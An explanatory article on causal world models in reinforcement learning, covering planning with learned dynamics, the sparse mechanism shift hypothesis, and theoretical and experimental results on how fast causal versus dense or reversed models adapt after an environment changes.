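# Causal world models and adaptation to changed environments

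## What is a causal world model, and in what ways can an environment change?

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. An agent, meaning a robot or program that chooses actions, can use the model to simulate possible courses of action before taking one. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term into machine learning in 1990. Engineers now use world models to control robot arms and test self-driving cars.

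A causal world model has a separate part for each quantity it predicts, and each part takes as input only the things that directly affect that quantity. Models are built this way because environments change. When a floor gets wet, or a car enters a country with different traffic rules, a previously accurate model makes wrong predictions. If the parts of the model match the parts of the environment, most of the model should remain correct and only a small part should need relearning.

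### How a planner uses a world model

Mathematically, a world model is an estimate of the transition function p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and the action a. The state may be a list of positions and velocities, or the output of an encoder, a neural network that turns a camera image into a grid of numbers. Some world models produce a full probability distribution, and others produce a single best guess. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, on data from 12 kinds of robot, to make a single best guess of the encoder's output for the next moment. To predict further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, together with the next action. This chain of predictions is called a rollout.

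Planning is then a search over rollouts. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes the procedure for a robot arm whose goal is given as a photograph of the desired end state. The planner randomly draws many action sequences of the same length. For each one, it runs the world model forward and measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal. It keeps the sequences that came closest, centres the next random draw on them, and repeats this for several rounds (the cross-entropy method). The robot carries out only the first action of the resulting sequence, then the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again.

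Because each search starts from a fresh observation, small prediction errors do not build up from one action to the next, though they still build up within a single search. Zholus and colleagues tested models on a simulated arm that had to reach around a kitchen appliance. Models trained with only two-step rollouts did poorly, and smaller ones often beat larger ones. After a final phase of training with ten-step rollouts and sharper images, performance rose steadily with the amount of computation used in training. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere.

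### Variables, mechanisms and the causal graph

So far the state has been one undivided block. A causal model splits it into variables, for instance the position and velocity of each object. The parents of a variable are its direct causes, and its mechanism is the rule that produces it from those parents. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, the paper that set out much of this programme, write a mechanism as an assignment

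Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ and Uᵢ for random noise. If the graph has no loops and the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint probability of all the variables splits into one term per variable:

p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(Xᵢ | PAᵢ).

In a world model the arrows run from the present to the next moment, so the same formula becomes

p(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ p(sᵢ′ | Pa(sᵢ′)),

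with the parents of each next value drawn from the current state and the action. This product form assumes that no hidden common cause links the next values, which is a strong assumption for a robot that sees the world through one camera. Where the physics is known, the graph follows from it. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that if a differential equation correctly describes the mechanisms of a system, one can read the parents off it: they are the quantities on which a variable's rate of change depends.

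A robot arm pushes a puck, a wooden block and a mug across a table. The puck's next velocity depends on its current velocity, the push and the friction under it. The block and the mug affect the puck only if they touch it. A freely sliding puck loses speed at the rate μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so it travels v²/(2μg) before it stops. Released at 1 metre per second with μ = 0.2, it travels about 25 centimetres. If someone glues a rubber pad to its underside and μ doubles, the puck stops after about 13 centimetres, while the block and the mug slide as before.

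A planner with the old model will push the puck too softly. Replanning with the same model does not fix this, because each new push is also too soft and covers only half of the remaining distance.

The rubber pad is an intervention: a change to one or a few mechanisms that leaves the others as they were. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, give the formula for the changed environment. If T is the set of variables whose mechanisms the intervention alters, then

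p(after) = ∏ p(sᵢ′ | Pa(sᵢ′)) for i outside T × ∏ p̃(sⱼ′ | Pa(sⱼ′)) for j in T.

Only the terms marked with a tilde are new. For the padded puck, T has one member. Causal theorists call this kind of change a soft intervention, because it alters how a variable responds to its parents. A hard intervention fixes the variable's value regardless of its parents, as when someone screws the puck to the table. Interventions need not be intentional, so changes caused by wear and weather count too. The robot's own pushes are not interventions in the sense used here, because they are ordinary inputs to the model.

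Both formulas keep the list of parents fixed. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) makes this explicit by defining a mechanism change as replacing some of the terms while the causal graph stays the same. This definition does not cover tying a string between the puck and the mug, which would add an arrow to the graph.

Lei and colleagues give the example of a driver who moves to a country where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. The position of vehicles relative to the edge of the road changes, but drivers still stop at red lights and stay in their lanes. A good model of traffic should therefore need to revise only the part that describes where on the road vehicles drive.

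Most world models in use are dense, meaning that every predicted variable may depend on every input. In a sparse model, each predicted variable depends on only a few inputs. With enough varied data, a dense model will learn to ignore inputs that make no difference. With less varied data, it may learn spurious dependences, which are links between variables that occurred together in training though neither affects the other. For example, if the mug happened to stand on the table only on days when someone had waxed the surface, a dense model may learn that a mug makes pucks slide further.

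### Kinds of change

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has a standard way to describe a family of related environments. A context, fixed for each episode, determines which version the agent faces. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the context can affect the transition function, the starting states, the observations and the reward. In its driving example, a different road surface changes the transitions, a different town changes the starting states, weather and light change what the cameras record, and a different journey changes the reward. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) uses the same four categories and finds that most of the studies it reviews vary the transitions. Added and removed objects should have their own row here because a causal graph has a fixed place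 for each variable.

| What changes | On the table | On the road | Part of the problem affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanism | A rubber pad doubles the puck's friction | Traffic keeps to the other side | The transition function |
| The distribution of states | The puck starts in a rarely used corner | City streets replace motorways | Which states occur, and how often |
| The set of objects | Someone removes the mug | More vehicles arrive at a junction | The number of variables |
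| Appearance | Someone moves the camera | Fog or darkness | The observations |
| The goal | The puck should end up at the left edge | A new destination | The reward or goal image |

Real events do not respect the rows. Heavy rain both blurs the camera image and makes the road slippery.

The causal argument applies most directly to changed mechanisms, where the model should have little to relearn. When only the distribution of states changes, the true mechanisms stay the same, so a correct model has nothing to relearn. The learned mechanisms must still be accurate in states that were rare in training, and a spurious dependence is the kind of error that stays hidden until such states occur. Similarly, if a mug has no influence on a puck, removing the mug should not change predictions about the puck. Lei and colleagues treat this as a special case in which a correct causal model stays accurate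 without relearning. Adding an object is harder to handle because the model needs a mechanism for it, and a graph with a fixed list of variables has no place for one.

The argument, at least in its basic form, mostly doesn't cover changes in appearance. Moving the camera doesn't change the physics of the table, but the encoder may now produce different numbers for the same scene, and then every mechanism receives unfamiliar input. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that most work on causality takes the variables as given. They call the task of finding these variables in raw data causal representation learning, and regard it as a central open problem.

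A planner can adapt to a changed goal without causal structure, because it can use any world model, dense or sparse, to search for actions that lead to the new target. Zholus and colleagues' robots do this from a single image of the new goal.

### The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis

The formulas above do not guarantee that T is small. An environment could change in every mechanism at once, and a causal model would then have to relearn everything, as any other model would. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that this seldom happens. Schölkopf and colleagues write that small changes in a distribution tend to show up "in a sparse or local way" in the causal factorisation and should usually not affect all of its terms together.

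The hypothesis draws on an older idea, the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which says that the mechanisms of a system "do not inform or influence each other". Changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The standard example is temperature data from weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, and the two countries' stations are at different altitudes, so their data differ overall. But the rule that gives temperature from altitude is nearly the same in both countries, because the physics of the atmosphere does not depend on where the stations are.

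Changes are sparse in this sense only when the probabilities are factorised causally. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of rain and umbrellas. In a version with invented numbers, it rains on 20% of days, and a commuter carries an umbrella on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. If she moves to a town where it rains on half of all days, only the first number changes. If the same facts are described backwards, starting from the umbrella, all three numbers change: the chance that she carries one rises from 26% to 50%, the chance of rain given an umbrella from 69% to 90%, and the chance of rain given no umbrella from 3% to 10%. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) prove for two variables that if either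 causal mechanism changes, both terms of the backward description change, barring exact coincidences in the numbers. This is why adapting a causal model is expected to take less data.

The hypothesis can be read as a weak or a strong claim. Perry and colleagues formalise it as 0 < |T| < d, where T is the set of mechanisms that change and d is the total number of mechanisms. A change to 99 of 100 mechanisms satisfies this condition, but a learner would then have to relearn almost everything. The practical argument holds only if |T| is much smaller than d.

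It also depends on the choice of variables. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) gives gravity and friction as typical examples of what differs between contexts. A pad under one puck alters one mechanism, but a change in gravity alters how the puck, the block and the mug all slow down, so in a graph with one variable per object, every mechanism changes. If gravity has its own variable, the same event changes only a single term. The driver abroad is ambiguous in the same way, because the new rule is one rule but affects every vehicle on the road.

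Bengio and colleagues argue that changes should be sparse because many of them come from the actions of agents, and an agent can seldom influence many underlying variables at a time. This is plausible for a person with a rubber pad, but less obviously true of a frost, which alters the contact between the road and every tyre on it.

The ideas began in economics and later reached machine learning. In 1944, Trygve Haavelmo assumed that one equation of an economic model could change while the others held, and Herbert Simon later proposed that the true causal order is the one that remains invariant under the right sort of intervention. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) applied the independence of mechanisms to machine learning. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf stated the hypothesis about sparse changes in nearly its present words. Bengio and colleagues built a learning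 method on it the same year, and the 2021 paper named it.

### Robustness and adaptation

After an environment changes, a model can be judged on zero-shot robustness, which means keeping its performance without any new training data, or on few-shot adaptation, which means recovering its performance from a small amount of data from the changed environment. The padded puck shows why a causal model might do well at both. Its predictions about the block and the mug should remain correct without new data, because their mechanisms and parents have not changed. It will mispredict the puck's motion at first, because the old data contain no information about how much friction the pad adds. At best, a few observed slides will be enough to correct those predictions.

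The distinction matters in practice because adaptation can be very slow. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that has overfitted to a simulator's quirks may need millions of real-world interactions to unlearn them, and sometimes never does.

One measure of robustness is the gap between an agent's reward in the training environments and its reward in the test environments. The 2021 survey of zero-shot generalisation notes that an agent acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, so a small gap indicates robustness only if the agent performed well in training. The survey also classes an agent as zero-shot if it uses its memory of the current episode to adjust its behaviour, for example by pushing the puck once, registering how far it slid and pushing harder the next time. Other researchers might call that adaptation, so results reported as zero-shot generalisation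 and results reported as adaptation are not always comparable.

Better predictions, whether from robustness or adaptation, do not necessarily lead to better plans, because the planner uses the world model only to rank candidate actions. If the same push ranks first under both the old friction and the new, correcting the model does not change what the robot does.

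## Why should a model built from causal mechanisms need less data after a change?

The argument goes back to Bengio and colleagues, who made it for the simplest case, in which one variable, A, causes another, B. A learner can describe their joint distribution in the causal direction, as P(A)P(B | A), or in reverse, as P(B)P(A | B). Each description consists of two tables of probabilities with separate parameters. The two descriptions fit data from a single environment equally well, however much data there is. If A = i and B = j occur together in nᵢⱼ of n observations, multiplying the fitted tables gives a probability of nᵢⱼ/n in either direction. Any advantage of the causal description therefore has to appear when the environment changes.

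### The zero-gradient argument

Suppose the learner has fitted both descriptions well, and then P(A) changes but P(B | A) does not. The learner adapts by gradient descent, adjusting every parameter slightly after each new observation in the direction that makes the observation more probable. Proposition 1 of Bengio and colleagues gives three conditions under which a mechanism's parameters have an expected gradient of zero in the changed environment, meaning no adjustment on average: the learner estimated the mechanism correctly beforehand, the mechanism has the right parents in the model, and the true mechanism did not change.

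The proof is short. The log-probability of an observation is a sum with one term per mechanism,

log p(V) = Σᵢ log p_θᵢ(Vᵢ | PAᵢ),

and because the mechanisms have separate parameters, θᵢ appears only in the term for mechanism i. For any fixed values of the parents, the average gradient of that term is

Σᵥ p(v) ∂/∂θ log p_θ(v) = Σᵥ ∂/∂θ p_θ(v) = ∂/∂θ 1 = 0.

The first step works because the learned probabilities p_θ equal the true probabilities p. The result holds for each setting of the parents separately, so it still holds now that the parents take their values with different frequencies.

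The commuter carries an umbrella on 90% of wet days, and the learner stores this as a log-odds. In the wetter town, each wet day with an umbrella contributes a gradient of +0.1 and each wet day without one contributes −0.9. She still carries an umbrella on 90% of wet days, so the average gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. In the reverse description, the learned chance of rain given an umbrella is 69%, while the true chance has risen to 90%. The average gradient on umbrella days is 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21, and the parameter keeps changing until the learned chance matches the true one.

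The gradient for a correct mechanism is zero only on average. Single observations still change its parameters, so a learner that takes large steps will temporarily make the mechanism less accurate.

### Counting what must be relearned

A table for P(A) with N possible values has N − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities must sum to one. The table for P(B | A) has N such rows, so it has N(N − 1) free numbers. If only P(A) changes, a learner using the causal description has to relearn only N − 1 numbers. In the reverse description both tables change, as they did for the umbrella, so the learner has to relearn all N² − 1 numbers. For N = 10, the causal description requires relearning 9 numbers and the reverse description requires relearning 99.

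Bengio and colleagues use two older results from learning theory to link the number of parameters to the amount of data needed. The amount of data a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a model can fit, and the VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. This is the loosest step in the argument, and later work found that parameter counts are the wrong measure of how fast a model adapts.

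The size of the advantage also depends on which mechanism changes. If P(B | A) changes and P(A) does not, the causal description has 90 numbers to relearn and the reverse one has 99. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage would be smaller in this case. This case is more relevant to world models, because a rubber pad changes how the puck's next velocity depends on its parents.

Their experiment tested the favourable case, where P(A) changes and P(B | A) stays the same. They generated random distributions over two variables with ten values each, fitted both descriptions to a large amount of data, and then drew a new P(A) at random. They used 100 starting distributions and 100 changes to each, for 10,000 runs in total. After every new example, they measured how well each description predicted a test set from the changed environment. The causal description typically adapted faster.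 The gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and both descriptions eventually predicted equally well.

Bengio and colleagues wanted this result mainly to help discover causes. If the correct causal description adapts faster, speed of adaptation is evidence about which variable causes the other. Their learner started with equal probability on both directions and updated these probabilities after each short episode of adaptation. It converged on the true direction within 500 episodes.

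### From two variables to a world model

In a world model, time order fixes the direction of the causal arrows, because they run from one moment to the next and an effect cannot come before its cause. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization*, point out that the learner therefore only has to find out which pairs of variables have an arrow between them. In their setting, where the learner observes the full state, it can do this without special experiments.

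Coarse time steps make this harder. If the puck hits the block and the block hits the mug between two camera frames, the mug's velocity in the second frame depends on the puck's velocity in the first, even though the two never touch. The arrows in the causal graph still point forward in time, but there are more of them.

So the 9-against-99 comparison does not carry over directly to world models, because nobody needs to build one with its arrows reversed. The realistic alternative to a sparse causal model is a dense one, which has arrows that point the right way but too many of them. An invented example shows how much difference the extra arrows make. An environment with three actions and four variables, each with five possible values, has 5⁴ = 625 states and 625 × 3 = 1,875 state-action combinations.

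The crudest model is one joint table that stores a distribution over all 625 next states for each of the 1,875 state-action combinations, which takes 1,875 × 624 = 1,170,000 free numbers. A dense model with a separate predictor for each variable stores four distributions over five values for each combination, or 4 × 1,875 × 4 = 30,000 numbers. In the sparse model, one variable depends on itself and the action (5 × 3 × 4 = 60 numbers), and the other three each depend on themselves and one neighbour (5 × 5 × 4 = 100 numbers each). Now the friction changes for one of those three variables.

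| Model | Free numbers | Numbers to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| One joint table | 1,170,000 | 1,170,000 |
| Dense, one predictor per variable | 30,000 | 7,500 |
| Sparse, one predictor per variable | 360 | 100 |

Every entry in the joint table is a product of four probabilities, one of which has changed, so the whole table is out of date. In the dense model, 75% of the numbers stay the same, compared with 72% in the sparse model. Separate predictors are therefore enough to confine the change to one part of the model. Sparse parents make that part smaller, by a factor of 75 in this example, but they don't increase the share of the model that stays the same.

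Descriptions of the argument often treat these two effects as one. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024), for instance, contrasts causal models, where only parts need adapting, with non-causal factorisations, where the whole model needs fine-tuning. This is true of the reversed umbrella model but not of a dense world model with separate predictors. The zero-gradient proof still works if a predictor has unnecessary inputs, as long as none of them is an effect of the predicted variable and the learner has found that they make no difference.

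That last condition is harder for the dense model to meet because it had 30,000 numbers to estimate. If it has learned a spurious dependence, such as the one between mugs and sliding pucks, it will have to relearn that predictor once mugs appear on unwaxed tables, even though the mechanism did not change.

### Why shared weights undo the confinement

The zero-gradient proof holds only if each parameter belongs to a single mechanism. Most neural networks don't meet this condition, because all their predictions pass through the same hidden layers. When the friction under the puck changes, training on the error in the puck's predicted motion changes the weights in those layers. The same weights are used to predict the mug, so a prediction that was correct becomes slightly wrong, and the network needs more data to correct it.

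Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, observed this kind of damage in two well-known deep world models, PlaNet and DreamerV2. The task was to steer a jointed arm to one of two targets, which gave rewards of 4 and 2. After training, the researchers lowered the reward of 4 to 1 and let the agent see only the area around that target. An agent with a good model should then head for the other target from anywhere outside that area, but neither system learned to do this.

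DreamerV2 failed in different ways depending on whether the researchers kept the old data in its replay buffer, the store of past experience it trains on. When they kept the data, DreamerV2 continued to overestimate the reduced reward. When they cleared the buffer and refilled it with a few random episodes, the system learned the new reward, but its predictions for the rest of the space became badly wrong. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) calls this the interference-forgetting dilemma. The experiment changed the reward in one region, not a mechanism of the dynamics, but a change to a mechanism would cause errors elsewhere in the same way.

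Limiting how many weights the predictions share reduces the problem. Wan and colleagues built a linear model on sparse features, so learning about one input changed the predictions for only a few others. In a simulated task of driving a car out of a valley, it adapted almost perfectly to a change in reward, while a neural-network version of the same method did not. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, apply the same idea to a model with a very wide hidden layer, where each new observation updates only the few weights it activates. Their agent learned a sequence of tasks without losing old skills and outperformed agents with deep world models. The dynamics in those tests stayed the same, so the results show that sparse updates protect old knowledge, but not how quickly such a model would replace a mechanism that had changed.

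Deep networks can retain what they learned about old tasks while learning new ones. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) reports that when agents of the DreamerV3 family were trained on a sequence of tasks with all old data kept, their world models retained nearly everything measurable about the old tasks. The actor, the separate network that chooses actions, lost the old skills. In that setting, however, the old data were still accurate for the old tasks. After a friction change, the old data about the mug are still accurate but the old data about the puck are not, and an ordinary replay buffer mixes the two.

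*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) tests a compromise for changes in the dynamics themselves. The method detects an abrupt change from a rise in the model's prediction errors, then discards the old data but keeps the learned representation. In tests with two kinds of change and three random seeds, it recovered faster than both continued training and a fresh dynamics model. This suggests that some of what a model learns before the dynamics change remains useful afterward.

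### How much data does a factored model need?

The number of free parameters is only a proxy for the amount of data needed, but for environments with finitely many states, theorists have bounded the data directly. In *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, Osband and Van Roy (2014) start from the result that any algorithm that must work in every environment will, in some of them, need a number of steps at least proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. They show that if the learner is told how the environment factorises, the reward it loses while learning depends on the number of parameters in the factored description, which may be exponentially smaller.

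*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) improved on such results by using each observed transition as an example for several mechanisms at once. In favourable cases, the data requirement then grows with the size of the largest mechanism rather than the sum of all of them. For the invented environment above, the relevant sizes are 1,875 without factorisation, 15 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 90 for the sum, and 25 for the largest. The method also allows the factorisation to be only approximately true, although this introduces some error. It assumes that the learner can request a sample from any state and action, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real robot.

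A global factorisation rarely holds exactly, because objects that usually ignore each other sometimes collide. Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, therefore divide the combinations of state and action into m regions, each with its own local graph. Their theorem gives the number of observations n that each mechanism needs for each combination of values of its parents:

n ≥ c k² |cᵢ| log(|S||A|/δ) / ε².

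Here k is the number of mechanisms, |cᵢ| is the number of values a mechanism's output can take, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and c is a constant. With that much data, the predicted distribution is within ε of the true one for every state and action, with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor k² arises because the errors of the k mechanisms can add up. Each mechanism's estimate must therefore be k times as accurate as the whole, which takes k² times as many observations.

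Adding up over all parent values, Pitis and colleagues obtain a total of

N ≥ c m k² (|S|²|A|/m²)^(1/k) log(|S||A|/δ) / ε²,

whereas a model of the full state needs c |S|²|A| log(|S||A|/δ) / ε². The exponent 1/k is the source of the exponential saving.

If we leave out constants, logarithms and ε, this reasoning gives a data requirement of about 1,170,000 for the joint table in the invented environment. A dense model with separate predictors needs 16 × 5 × 1,875 = 150,000, and the sparse model needs 16 × 5 × 25 = 2,000. Separate predictors therefore reduce the requirement about eightfold, and sparse parents reduce it by a further factor of 75.

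The theorem applies to tables of counts, with separate parameters for each mechanism in each region. The learner must already have the local graphs, and its experience must be spread evenly over the possible values of the parents. A robot that pushes the puck gently a thousand times and hard twice does not meet the last condition. Pitis and colleagues expect the number of regions to grow exponentially with the number of mechanisms, but they argue that local graphs still reduce the data needed exponentially.

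These results concern learning from scratch, and they make the case for sparse *changes* look weaker than the case for sparse *parents*. If all four mechanisms of the invented environment changed at once, each new transition would still provide an example for every one, so the learner could refill the four small tables at the same time. If only one mechanism changes, the learner can allot its whole error tolerance to that mechanism, which removes the factor k² (16 here). It also does not have to revisit situations that matter only for the others. For example, a robot relearning how the puck slides does not need to stage new collisions between the block and the mug.

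Mutti and colleagues ask a more ambitious question: can an agent learn from a few environments and then plan in a new one without any data from it? They assume a possibly infinite family of environments and define its causal structure as the set of arrows that all of them share. Their guarantee has four main assumptions:

- Each variable has at most Z parents in the shared structure.
- The shared part of the dynamics predicts every environment to within λ.
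- The M training environments have no arrows in common beyond those that the whole family shares.
- The peculiarities of the training environments cancel out on average.

The agent can then plan in any new environment of the family and lose at most ε + ε_λ compared with the best possible plan. The data required is on the order of M H⁶ d³ Z² n^(5Z+3) / ε², up to logarithmic factors, where H is the length of the task, d is the number of state variables and n is the number of values each can take. More data reduces ε but not ε_λ = 2λH³dn^(2Z+1), which comes from the part of the dynamics that the environments do not share. Mutti and colleagues call this term unavoidable without data from the new environment.

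In practice the guarantee is very weak. For four variables with five values each, two parents per variable and tasks of ten steps, ε_λ is 25 million times λ, while the total reward can be at most 10. The bound is therefore informative only if λ is below 0.0000004. Such a small λ also rules out the rubber pad, because a single strongly changed mechanism makes λ large. The theorem concerns zero-shot robustness to differences that are slight everywhere, whereas the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis concerns differences that may be large but occur in few places. In Mutti and colleagues' small simulation, with three training environments, the agent did better than the bound would suggest and came close to the best achievable value in an unseen environment.

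Other theorists have studied adaptation to sparse changes directly, but with a different meaning of "sparse". *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes* (2025) models the dynamics of each environment as a shared part plus a sparse difference, and proves that a learner that has the shared part needs less data in the new environment. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) considers an environment that changes at known times. Each change affects at most a fraction ε of the entries in the environment's joint transition table and in its reward table. For every state and action, the algorithm starts from the newest data and adds older data as long as the estimates remain consistent with one another. Over time, the average loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of √(ε/H), where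 H is now the number of observations between changes.

This guarantee requires ε to be at most 2/|S|, which is 0.32% of the table when there are 625 states. A blocked route, one of Maity and colleagues' examples, can meet this limit because it affects only the few states next to the obstacle. A change in friction exceeds the limit because it alters every entry of the joint table, even though it changes only one mechanism. None of these theorems covers a large change to one mechanism of a model that the agent has learned with a neural network, which is the case that motivates causal world models.

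### The premises of the argument

The case for faster adaptation depends on several premises, and each can fail separately.

1. **The change affects few mechanisms.** Bengio and colleagues concede that this is hard to verify directly. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) offers a reason to expect it, with an example in which a child chooses a starting position and a light barrier measures the resulting speed. Replacing the child, or moving the light barrier, is a single action that changes one causal mechanism.

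2. **The model's variables are the causal ones.** Bengio and colleagues also considered a learner that sees only mixtures of A and B. When each observed variable contains A and B in equal proportions, neither direction adapts faster than the other.

3. **The model includes all the direct causes.** Suppose a model predicts how far the puck slides from the push alone, and leaves out whether someone has waxed the table. If waxing becomes more common, the relation between push and distance changes, although the physics of sliding is the same as before.

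4. **The direct causes are few.** Without this, separate predictors still confine the change, but the part to be relearned is as large as in a dense model. Whether real dynamics are this sparse is an empirical question.

5. **The unchanged mechanisms are accurate wherever the new environment leads.** A puck with a rubber pad arrives at the block more slowly. If slow collisions were rare in training, the model may predict them badly, and the block's mechanism will need new data even though it has not changed.

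6. **Each mechanism has its own parameters.** This is a design choice, and it has a price. Pitis and colleagues gave every variable its own network and remarked that the design was probably a poor one, because the networks could not share what they learned about common inputs.

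## When does the causal model lose its advantage?

The number of parameters a model has to relearn is only a rough guide to how fast it will adapt. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021) point out that the standard guarantees for gradient descent depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many there are. By this measure, a causal model should adapt faster after some changes and slower after others. The slower cases are exceptions to the original argument, which also came from Bengio's group.

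### Distance instead of parameter counts

Le Priol and colleagues compare the causal and the reversed model of a cause X and an effect Y, each with K possible values. Both models fit the old environment perfectly, so their predictions are equally bad right after the change. If one recovers faster, it is not because it started with a smaller error.

The bound comes from tracking the distance between the current parameters θₜ and the nearest parameters θ* that fit the new environment. After each observation, gradient descent takes a step of size γ against the gradient gₜ of the loss, which here is the negative log-probability of the observation. Multiplying out the square gives

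‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² = ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2γ gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) + γ²‖gₜ‖².

The loss is convex in these parameters (its graph never curves downwards), so gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) is at least as large as the excess loss, the amount by which the loss at θₜ exceeds the loss at θ*. If no gradient is longer than B, then

excess loss at step t ≤ (‖θₜ − θ*‖² − ‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖²) / 2γ + γB²/2.

When we add this up over T steps, the squared distances cancel except for the first and the last, so they contribute at most δ = ‖θ₀ − θ*‖², the squared distance between the old and the new optimum. The average excess loss is therefore at most δ/(2γT) + γB²/2. With the best step size, this bound is B√(δ/T), so B²δ/ε² observations are enough to reach an average excess loss of ε. B is 2 for both descriptions, whatever K is, so their bounds differ only in δ.

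A smaller upper bound does not prove faster learning, so Le Priol and colleagues also ran experiments. They found that models that started closer to their new optimum had less error after 100 observations.

### Changes to the cause and changes to the effect

The commuter example shows how the two distances compare. Suppose each description stores its probabilities as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). When she moves to the wetter town, the chance of rain rises from 20% to 50%, and its log-odds rise from −1.39 to 0. That is the only change in the causal description, so δ = 1.39² = 1.92. In the reversed description, the log-odds of an umbrella move by 1.05, and the log-odds of rain move by 1.39 twice, once for days with an umbrella and once for days without. The squared changes add up to 1.09 + 1.92 + 1.92 = 4.94, about 2.6 times the causal distance.

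The number 1.39 recurs because of Bayes' rule. The log-odds of rain given an umbrella are the log-odds of rain plus a term that depends only on how she reacts to the weather. She has not changed her habits, so every row of the reversed table shifts by the full change in the log-odds of rain. With K possible values there are K such rows, and each contains its own copy of the change. This is the proof of Proposition 1 of Le Priol and colleagues: after an intervention on the cause,

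δ(reversed) ≥ K × δ(causal).

Here distance and parameter counting agree, since counting also gives the causal model an advantage of about K.

The causal description can lose its advantage when the effect changes. Suppose the commuter starts ignoring the weather and carries an umbrella on 5% of wet and dry days alike. Both descriptions have to drop the link between rain and umbrellas, which adds 9.66 to each squared distance. But the causal description stores the new rate twice, once for wet days and once for dry days, while the reversed description stores it once. The squared distance is 27.0 for the causal description and 13.3 for the reversed one. If she carried the umbrella on half of all days instead, the causal description would have a slightly smaller squared distance, 9.7 against 10.7. With these numbers, the causal description has the smaller distance whenever the new rate is between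 39% and 93%.

Proposition 2 gives the general rule for an effect that no longer depends on its cause:

δ(causal) − δ(reversed) = (K − 1)(‖s* − c‖² − R²).

The vector s* describes the new distribution of the effect, and the centre c and radius R depend only on the old environment. The causal model has the shorter distance only if s* falls within R of c. If cause and effect were independent before the change, R is zero and the causal model is never closer.

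Le Priol and colleagues ran their experiments with K = 20 and 100 random starting distributions, each with one random change to the cause and one to the effect. They drew the starting distributions from two priors. The "dense" prior, which Bengio and colleagues had also used, makes all conditional distributions equally likely, so most of them spread their probability over many values. Under this prior, the effect nearly always has a more even distribution than the cause, so a learner could tell them apart without any intervention. The "sparse" prior removes this asymmetry and makes a few values of the effect very likely for each value of the cause.

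| What changed | Dense prior | Sparse prior |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | Causal model clearly faster | Causal model slightly faster |
| The effect | Reversed model faster | No consistent winner |
| Average of five changes to each | Causal model faster | No visible difference |

Under the dense prior, R² is only about 2.6, and a randomly chosen new distribution almost always falls outside that radius. The causal model still does better on average because its lead after a change to the cause is larger than its deficit after a change to the effect. Under the sparse prior, the initial error is about ten times as large after a change to the effect as after a change to the cause, so the average mostly reflects changes to the effect, where neither model has an advantage. Lin, Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they added a third variable that influences both cause and effect (*Adaptation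 Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models*, 2023).

Physical dynamics probably resemble the sparse prior more, because the current state usually leaves only a few likely next states. If so, Bengio and colleagues' experiment used the kind of distribution that most favours the causal model.

### What carries over to a world model

The distance measure is still useful for world models, where the realistic alternative is a dense model rather than a reversed one. In the invented environment with four variables, the sparse model predicts the changed variable with a table of 25 rows, while a dense model uses 1,875. If the new friction shifts the log-odds in every row by the same amount, the squared distance is 75 times as large for the dense model. The dense model adapts slowly because, like the reversed umbrella model, it stores many copies of the fact that changed.

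Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, a change is small if it affects few mechanisms, but squared distance depends mostly on the largest parameter shifts. If a light frost shifts one parameter in each of ten mechanisms by 0.3, the squared distance is 10 × 0.3² = 0.9. If a rubber pad shifts one parameter of one mechanism by 2, the squared distance is 2² = 4. By this measure, the frost is the easier change to learn, although it affects ten times as many mechanisms.

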